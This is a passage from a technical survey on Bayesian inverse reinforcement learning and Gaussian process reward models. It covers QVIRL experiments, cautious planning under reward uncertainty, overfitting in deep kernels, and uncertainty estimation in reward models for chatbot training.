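In Lunar Lander and Highway, QVIRL reached roughly the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods reached a similar level with 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in Highway.

For each Atari game, the researchers used 20 demonstrations by a trained network. They compared QVIRL with IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of the action values, and with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions without learning a reward. The last two columns give the log likelihood of expert actions that the methods had not seen. Values closer to zero are better.

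| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Pong, log likelihood | Space Invaders, log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 | −14.8 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 | −12.4 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | 658 ± 34 | −8.8 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 | −2.1 | −5.2 |

QVIRL's scores are within one standard error of IQ-Learn's in both games. QVIRL predicts the expert's actions much better, partly because it averages over its uncertainty and so rarely gives the expert's choice a tiny probability. The Pong score is weak evidence about the learned reward, since copying the expert alone earned 19.1. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

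Bajgar and colleagues call QVIRL the first Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning to train from raw pixels. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, had already produced a distribution over rewards for Atari games from video. But their method requires preferences between demonstrations, and it pretrains its image-processing network and then freezes it. QVIRL doesn't require preferences, and it trains its network jointly with the rest of the model.

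QVIRL can also choose which demonstrations to request. In Lunar Lander, it began with one demonstration and selected starting positions from 100 candidates, and the expert then showed ten steps from each selected position. The researchers tried one selection rule designed to gain information about the reward and another designed to reduce the risk of a bad policy. Both did much better than random selection, the only alternative tested there. In gridworlds, QVIRL's requests were nearly as useful as ValueWalk's, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. This is a useful advance because *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an earlier variational method's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing requests.

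### Avoiding a tile of unknown reward

A small gridworld illustrates how an agent can use the uncertainty in its reward estimates. The learner knows every reward almost exactly, except for one tile on the right, where the prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which leaves unclear whether the tile is worth crossing. The agent then starts in the bottom right corner. It can reach the goal by going up through the unknown tile, which is the shorter route, or by going left around it.

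When the agent planned with the posterior mean, going up was worth 8.0 and going left 5.2, so it crossed the tile. When the researchers subtracted two standard deviations from the mean, the value of going up fell to 2.7 and the agent went around. The drop implies that the standard deviation of the tile's reward was still roughly 3. If the designer made the agent less cautious by subtracting only one standard deviation, going up would be worth about 5.4 and the agent would still cross.

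A smooth prior could also change the agent's decision. If the unknown tile is in the corridor, between two cells whose rewards are known exactly, and still has a prior standard deviation of 10, the neighbours reduce this to 5.9 under a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, and to 1.7 with ℓ = 2. An agent with the longer length scale would be far more willing to cross, but, as with the rover, its confidence would be misplaced if the tile were a pit.

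Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had earlier used reward uncertainty similarly in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treated a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment. Their simulated robot trained on grass and dirt, then met lava, which the designer had forgotten to penalise. It avoided the lava by planning for the worst of several plausible reward functions. The same caution would keep it away from anything else it had never seen, such as a giant pot of gold in their example.

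Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had to decide whether to apply the worst case to each step separately or to the whole path. In the corridor, the total reward of cells 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1.79 under the usual kernel. Subtracting one standard deviation at each cell removes 2, which would be right only if the two rewards were perfectly correlated. The step-by-step method therefore ignores the correlations given by the kernel. They still found it more reliable, probably because few of the reward functions in their limited sample were bad for every kind of terrain at once.

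A cautious agent also needs a sensible zero point for reward. Under the anchored kernel of the mini-golf study, the reference shot has a reward of 0 with no uncertainty. An agent that subtracts standard deviations from its reward estimates would favour that shot only because the designer picked it as the reference.

The benefit of caution was small in the 100 random gridworlds. The researchers planned for the average return in the worst 10% of plausible reward functions, and used ValueWalk's samples to score the resulting policies:

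| Policy | Average return | Average in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| QVIRL, planning with the mean | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| ValueWalk, planning with the mean | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 107.7 | 62.1 |

QVIRL's cautious policy scored 17 points lower on average and less than one point higher in the bad cases, a gain well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues take the gap between QVIRL and ValueWalk as a sign that QVIRL captures the extremes of the posterior less well than its centre.

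### No test of the smooth prior

None of these experiments shows whether the smooth priors helped. The calibration test used independent rewards, so it checks the variational approximation but not the kernel. The Lunar Lander, Highway and Atari experiments used smooth priors but didn't include a run of QVIRL with an independent prior for comparison. The competing methods differ from QVIRL in too many other ways for comparisons with them to isolate the effect of the prior.

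The neural network generalises between similar inputs whatever the prior is, so good scores on new screens are not evidence that the kernel helps. The most informative test would be to repeat the active-learning experiment in Lunar Lander with the prior covariances between different states set to zero. If the questions became less useful, that would show that the kernel was partly responsible for their usefulness in the original experiment.

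### Training the prior along with the posterior

In Lunar Lander and Highway, the program adjusts the length scales and the prior standard deviation in the same steps as the neural network, so it doesn't need a separate fit to approximate the marginal likelihood. The kernel can also adapt to the task, which helps because the initial length scales are so short.

In GPIRL's joint fit, shrinking the rewards and the signal variance together could increase the objective without limit. QVIRL cannot improve its objective without limit in the same way, because neither the KL divergence nor the negative log probability of the actions can fall below zero. But a trainable prior is still a weaker constraint than a fixed one, because training can adjust it to fit the rewards it is meant to constrain. Suppose QVIRL gives a reward a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the prior mean is 0. With the prior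 variance fixed at 1, the divergence is 2.0. If training can raise the prior variance to 5, the divergence falls to 0.8.

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) shows that kernels with very many hyperparameters can overfit the marginal likelihood, and warns that the same can happen with variational objectives. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) disputes part of the explanation and argues that data fit still helps to determine the hyperparameters. QVIRL's prior has only 13 trainable parameters in Lunar Lander and 31 in Highway, so it can move towards the posterior but cannot match it. For Atari, the designers avoided the problem by fixing all of the prior's parameters, so data cannot correct its weights.

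The remaining choice is how heavily to weight the divergence. In a gridworld, Bayes' rule determines the weight. With continuous states, there is no complete list of states to sum over, and the divergence depends on how many states are in a batch and how close together they are. A related problem is that the divergence between distributions over whole functions can be infinite. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) replaces it with a version that is always finite. QVIRL divides the divergence by the number of states in the batch and multiplies it by a weight λ that the designer sets.

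In standard variational inference, halving the weight of the divergence has the same effect as counting every observation twice. In the corridor, a reading of 1 with a noise variance of 0.25 gave a posterior mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.20. Halving the weight changes these to 0.89 and 0.11, and doubling it changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. The weight therefore changes the error bars that a cautious agent relies on. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as robust to this choice but do not report the λ they used, and the gridworld calibration test cannot check the claim because it does not use λ.

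## Learned features in deep Gaussian processes and language-model reward models

The Atari kernel uses a hand-designed measure of similarity between game screens. A program can also learn similarity from data, by transforming the features before the kernel compares them. This is necessary when states with different rewards have very similar values of the original features, because no choice of length scale helps in that case.

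### Why no length scale works in binary world

Wulfmeier and colleagues built a benchmark called binary world that has this problem. Each cell of a grid has a blue or red dot. A cell's reward is 1 if the three-by-three block around it has four blue dots, −1 if it has five, and 0 otherwise. The features are the nine colours in the block, coded here as 1 for blue and 0 for red.

A block with four blue dots has a different reward from all nine of its nearest neighbours, the blocks that differ from it in one dot. Five of them have five blue dots and a reward of −1, and the other four have three blue dots and a reward of 0. Two blocks that each have four blue dots, with none in the same place, have equal rewards, but a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 gives them a correlation of 0.02. The same kernel gives two blocks that differ in one dot a correlation of 0.61, even if their rewards are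 opposite.

Suppose an agent knows the exact rewards of all nine neighbours of a four-blue block. With a prior mean of 0, the predicted reward of the block is

−5ρ / (1 + 8ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between blocks that differ in one dot. At ℓ = 1 this is −0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.40, so the true reward of 1 is more than four standard deviations away. The prediction is negative for every length scale. A separate length scale for each dot would not help much either, because all nine dots matter equally.

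Using the number of blue dots as the kernel's feature would solve the problem, because a single visit to a four-blue block would then reveal the reward of all 126 such blocks.

### Two Gaussian processes in a row

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015), Jin, Damianou and colleagues tried to learn such features from demonstrations. In their model, one Gaussian process turns the given features into a few hidden features, with a little noise added, and a second turns those into a reward. The reward determines the demonstrator's actions through the same maximum-entropy model as in GPIRL.

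In binary world, one hidden feature that rises steadily with the number of blue dots would be enough. This feature is a smooth function of the nine colours, so the first Gaussian process can represent it easily. The second has to represent a sharp change between four and five blue dots, but only along that one feature.

Before any data arrive, the hidden layer hardly changes which states count as similar. Suppose there is one hidden feature without noise, and both kernels are squared exponentials with v = 1 and ℓ = 1. If the hidden features of two states have correlation ρ, their difference is Gaussian with variance 2(1 − ρ). Averaging the second kernel over that difference gives the covariance of the two rewards:

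1 / √(3 − 2ρ)

This is 0.75 for blocks that differ in one dot and 0.58 for blocks that differ in eight, so nearby blocks still count as more similar. The advantage comes with data, which can change the hidden features until two distant blocks have the same values. An ordinary Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters cannot change its kernel in response to data.

The reward is Gaussian given the hidden features, but not after averaging over them, so the usual posterior formulas no longer apply. Jin and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood of the demonstrations. The bound is higher when the hidden features and rewards explain the demonstrated actions, and lower when the first layer departs from its prior. To make the calculation possible, they replace the hidden features and the rewards at the inducing points with single best estimates. They do the same when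 they predict rewards in a new world, so their predictions have no error bars.

Jin and colleagues scored each method by how far its policy's return fell below that of the best policy. In binary world, both the deep Gaussian process and GPIRL did well on the grid where they had learned, but the deep version did much better on new grids. A plot of its hidden features shows states with the same reward in clear clusters, whereas they are mixed together in the original features. The deep version also beat GPIRL in object world and highway driving, and its driver was the least likely to speed near the police. Jin and colleagues did not compare it with the neural network that Wulfmeier and colleagues had tested on binary world, so the results don't show whether the second layer has to be a Gaussian process.

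### Deep kernels and how they overfit

A deep kernel uses a neural network g to compute the features and then applies a standard kernel:

k_deep(x, x′) = k( g(x), g(x′) )

A kernel applied to a neural network's features is always valid, because it is an ordinary kernel with different inputs. The network maps each state to a single list of hidden features instead of a distribution over them, so the model is still a Gaussian process and the posterior formulas apply. The network's weights, which may number in the millions, become hyperparameters of the kernel. The usual way to set them is to maximise the marginal likelihood.

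In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk tested deep kernel learning for overfitting on 200 data points with a single input feature, using a network with more than 5,000 weights and a squared exponential kernel. The fitted curve was jagged, and erratic outside the range of the data. A squared exponential kernel without the network gave a smooth, sensible curve. Even the same network without a Gaussian process, trained to minimise squared error, overfitted less.

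Their explanation starts from the signal and noise variances. Multiplying both by s multiplies the covariance matrix C by s, which changes the data-fit term to −½ yᵀC⁻¹y/s and subtracts (n/2) log s from the complexity term, where n is the number of data points. The best s is yᵀC⁻¹y/n, which makes the data-fit term exactly −n/2. With 200 points that is −100 for any kernel, and in the experiment the term settled near −100. After fitting, two kernels can therefore differ only in the complexity term, which improves when the kernel correlates the data points more strongly. A flexible network can correlate all of them, including those that should stay distinct. In the experiment, the fitted correlations were close to 1 everywhere.

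*Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, by the four researchers who introduced the method under that name, objects that the best s itself depends on the data and the kernel. The two-cell corridor supports this objection. With rewards of 1 and −1, no noise and the best signal variance, the log marginal likelihood is −½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) plus a constant, which falls as the correlation ρ rises. With two equal rewards, the logarithmic term changes sign, so the likelihood rises with ρ. The observed rewards therefore still determine whether a higher correlation increases the likelihood.

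However, a large network can get around this safeguard by giving every training state a hidden feature equal to its noisy reading. The readings are then a linear function of this feature, which a kernel with a very long length scale fits with little complexity penalty. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) likewise warns that a deep kernel can overfit while appearing to have low complexity.

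Ober and colleagues also found overfitting on real data. In one test, a model estimated people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces. They first trained a network in the usual way, then trained it further together with the Gaussian process. When they raised the number of photographs per training step from 100 to 200, the training objective, a stand-in for the marginal likelihood, improved from 1.03 to 1.43 per photograph. But the average log density of the true ages in the test set fell from −4.74 to −10.43. The typical error shrank slightly, so this drop came mainly from worse uncertainty estimates.

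They tried three remedies:

- **Small batches.** Using few examples per training step adds randomness, which makes it harder for the network to fit noise. They consider this the main reason deep kernels often work in practice.
- **A frozen network.** The program trains the network in the usual way, then fixes it and fits only the Gaussian process. With 200 photographs per step, this reduced the typical error from 0.34 to 0.23, although results varied a lot between runs.
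- **Averaging over the weights.** The program samples many settings of the network instead of choosing one. This removed the overfitting on the 200 points, and on the photographs it reduced the typical error to 0.16.

On the photographs, an ordinary network with sampled weights also reached 0.16, with nearly the same log density (0.39 against 0.42). Most of that improvement therefore came from the averaging, not the Gaussian process. But on a separate image-classification task, the Gaussian process gave clearly better probabilities.

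As a remedy, the response also proposes maximising a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the predictions made from the first few data points. The remedy helps most with small data sets.

### Training a language model on chemical yields

In *GOLLuM*, Ranković and Schwaller (2025) used a language model as the network in a deep kernel. They described each chemical reaction in a short standard text. The language model turned this text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a Gaussian process with a Matérn 5/2 kernel predicted the reaction's yield from the embedding. They trained the language model and the kernel's hyperparameters together by maximising the marginal likelihood. To limit the number of trainable weights, they added small trainable matrices to the language model (LoRA) and kept its original weights fixed.

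The main test used 3,955 reactions with known yields, divided among five products. For each product, the program chose 50 reactions one after another, aiming to find as many as possible of those with the top 5% of yields. It found 24% of them with fixed embeddings and 43% with trained ones, while random choices would find about 6%. Each product has about 40 such reactions, so training raised the count from 9 or 10 to about 17. The trained version also did well on 19 chemistry benchmarks with settings tuned on only one of them.

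Ranković and Schwaller also compared 14 fixed ways of representing reactions. Search results correlated strongly (0.92) with the ratio of the fitted length scale to the average distance between embeddings. A high ratio is a sign that reactions with similar embeddings tend to have similar yields, but it is reliable only if the embeddings are fixed, because the overfitted network in the experiment with 200 points also produced correlations near 1. The 43% is better evidence that the training found real structure, since it is based on reactions that the program had to pick before seeing their yields.

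Yields are measured numbers, but teaching a chatbot which answers people prefer requires learning from comparisons.

### Similarity between two answers

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt. Here a state is a prompt together with an answer. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Developers usually model the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer with the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward between the two answers.

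Most reward models are language models with a new final layer. The language model turns the prompt and answer into an embedding z, and the final layer multiplies each number in z by a weight and adds up the results:

r = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … = θᵀz

As with any weighted sum of features, independent Gaussian priors on the weights, with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, make this a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, here on the embeddings:

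k(z, z′) = zᵀz′ / λ

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which is the cosine of the angle between z and z′. Two answers therefore count as similar if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction, and as unrelated if they are at right angles.

After some comparisons, the Laplace approximation from the mini-golf study gives the weights a Gaussian posterior. Its covariance is H⁻¹, where

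H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, and w = p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability of the person's choice. The reward of an answer with embedding z has variance zᵀH⁻¹z.

For example, let λ = 1 and let three answers A, B and C have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). If someone compares A with C, the variance of A's reward falls only from 1 to 0.83, even with the largest possible w of ¼. The variance of B's reward falls only to 0.99, although B has a correlation of 0.8 with A and 0.6 with C. B is similar to both answers, so learning which of them is better gives almost no information about B's reward.

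This method takes little compute because, with 512 numbers in an embedding, H is a 512-by-512 matrix however many comparisons people make. But the kernel is inflexible, because an answer whose embedding is halfway between two others must have a reward halfway between theirs. The posterior also covers only the final layer and leaves out any uncertainty in the embeddings.

### Choosing which answers to compare

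Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used this posterior to choose questions. Their program draws a reward function at random and picks the answer that scores highest under it. It then picks a second answer for comparison, either another strong one or the one that makes the outcome most uncertain. A parameter α sets the balance between these two rules, from only the uncertainty rule at 0 to only the strong-answer rule at 1.

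The method was tested on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model in place of human judges. The ordinary method compared two random answers.

| Comparisons used for training | Random pairs | Chosen pairs, best α |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.7% (α = 0.5) |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 63.5% (α = 1) |

The percentages are the share of new pairs predicted correctly, and guessing would give 50%. With 1,400 comparisons, every tested α beat choosing pairs at random, but the gain is small compared with the variation between runs. The larger gain comes from a single run in which the ordinary method did worse than it had with less data. Cercola and colleagues also trained the last two layers of the network, about 6 million weights, while the posterior covered only about 512. The embeddings therefore kept changing during training, and the error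 bars don't account for that.

They also compared their method with a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel on a standard mathematical test function. With ten inputs, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while their method completed all 4,000. They attribute this to the poor scaling of Gaussian processes, but the failure probably came from the particular implementation, because 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 options, and a covariance matrix for 1,300 options takes about 14 megabytes.

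### Four ways to measure uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four kinds of reward model that estimate their own uncertainty:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Trained part |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | The Gaussian posterior above | Final layer only |
| Ensemble of heads | Disagreement among several small networks | The small networks only |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | Disagreement among several versions of the model | Added matrices throughout the model, and a final layer for each version |
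| Dropout | Disagreement when the program randomly switches off parts of the embedding | The language model |

Only the Bayesian linear head is a Gaussian process. The researchers leave the weights w out of H for speed, as some earlier work had done. Since w is at most ¼, this treats each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. In the example with answers A and C, the variance of A's reward would fall to 0.67 instead of 0.83. The error bars then depend on which answers people compared, but not on what they chose.

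Each model gives an answer an interval, r ± βu, where u is its estimated standard deviation. The researchers call a prediction confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Their main score is

T / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − F / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

where W is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, T the share it ranks correctly with confidence, and F the share it ranks wrongly with confidence. With W = 0.80, T = 0.30 and F = 0.02, the score is 0.30.

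The overlap test doesn't use the covariance between the two rewards. Before any data, the rewards of A and B in the example each have a standard deviation of 1, so with β = 1 their intervals overlap unless the predicted rewards differ by more than 2. But the difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.63, because the two embeddings are similar. The score therefore doesn't take into account that a Gaussian process predicts rewards jointly.

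The researchers trained the models on three sets of comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on the RewardBench benchmark. They started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions that other developers had trained as reward models on about 26 million pairs.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both learned from the smallest data set. The starting model mattered more than the method. With a general language model, the two methods that keep the embeddings fixed did worse than the two that retrain the model, but they improved considerably when they started from an existing reward model. This is expected of a linear kernel, because earlier training on the 26 million pairs had already arranged those embeddings so that a linear final layer could predict preferences.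 That training had in effect determined which answers are similar under the kernel.

Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models, so the comparison doesn't show which error bars would best keep a chatbot from exploiting mistakes in its reward.

### What ensembles do instead

An ensemble trains several reward models from different random starting points and uses the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, puts several small networks on top of fixed embeddings and takes the mean and standard deviation of their outputs. With no explicit kernel, similarity between answers depends on the networks' structure, starting values and training, so a designer cannot inspect or change it directly.

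Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so two networks in an ensemble can make the same prediction for every comparison even if one scores every answer 10 points higher. This gap looks like disagreement about every answer. The *RewardUQ* ensembles therefore include a penalty that pulls all scores towards zero. Another penalty keeps each network near its random starting point, so that the networks don't all become alike.

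Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how a chatbot's training should use such uncertainty. They assume an adversary that can make the reward worse but pays a cost for every departure from the model's beliefs. If the reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², training should use

μ − σ² / 2β

where β is now the price the adversary pays. They set it equal to the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. A very large β gives the plain mean, while for an ensemble the exact rule approaches the lowest member's score as β goes to zero.

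The Gaussian formula suits a Bayesian final layer, but it can fail for an ensemble. If eight of ten networks give an answer a score of 3 and two give it 0, then with β = 0.1 the exact rule gives 0.16, close to the lowest score, while the Gaussian formula gives −5.6, far below it. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider ensembles to require too much computation to run while a chatbot is training. They instead use a single reward model that predicts several quantiles of the reward, and adjust the resulting interval until it covers a chosen share of held-out ratings.

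### Non-linear kernels on embeddings

A squared exponential kernel on embeddings would allow the best answers to lie between worse ones in embedding space. *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) makes a similar argument about recommendations. Several quite different items may suit the same request, but a linear kernel can represent only one direction of improvement.

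*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses such a kernel on prompt embeddings. The method trains a language model on problems with automatically checkable answers, and a Gaussian process predicts how often the model will solve each problem. The method uses these predictions to decide how many attempts to make on each one. The success rate is the expected reward for a prompt, not for a particular answer, and it changes as the model learns. *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) uses a distance-based kernel on code embeddings to estimate a program's score before running it.

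The name "Gaussian process" does not reliably indicate which kernel a system uses. For example, *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the name for a model of reasoning-step rewards that is linear in the embeddings.

| System | Kernel on the embeddings | Its designers' name for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranković and Schwaller | Matérn 5/2 | Gaussian process |
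| *Adaptive Rollout Allocation* | Squared exponential | Gaussian process |
| *Exploration-Driven Optimization* | Linear | Gaussian process |
| Cercola and colleagues | Linear | Last-layer Laplace approximation |
| *RewardUQ*, Bayesian head | Linear | Bayesian linear regression |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | None written down | Ensemble |

None of these systems uses a non-linear kernel on embeddings to learn which answers people prefer. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) develops a theory of learning from comparisons with general kernels, but its kernels compare states and actions instead of embeddings.

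One likely reason is that an exact Gaussian process with a non-linear kernel would take too much computation. The smallest data set in *RewardUQ* has about 62,000 pairs, or up to 124,000 different answers, which is too many for this method. Inducing points would reduce the computation, but someone would have to show that the result outperforms a linear kernel, which already suits the embeddings.
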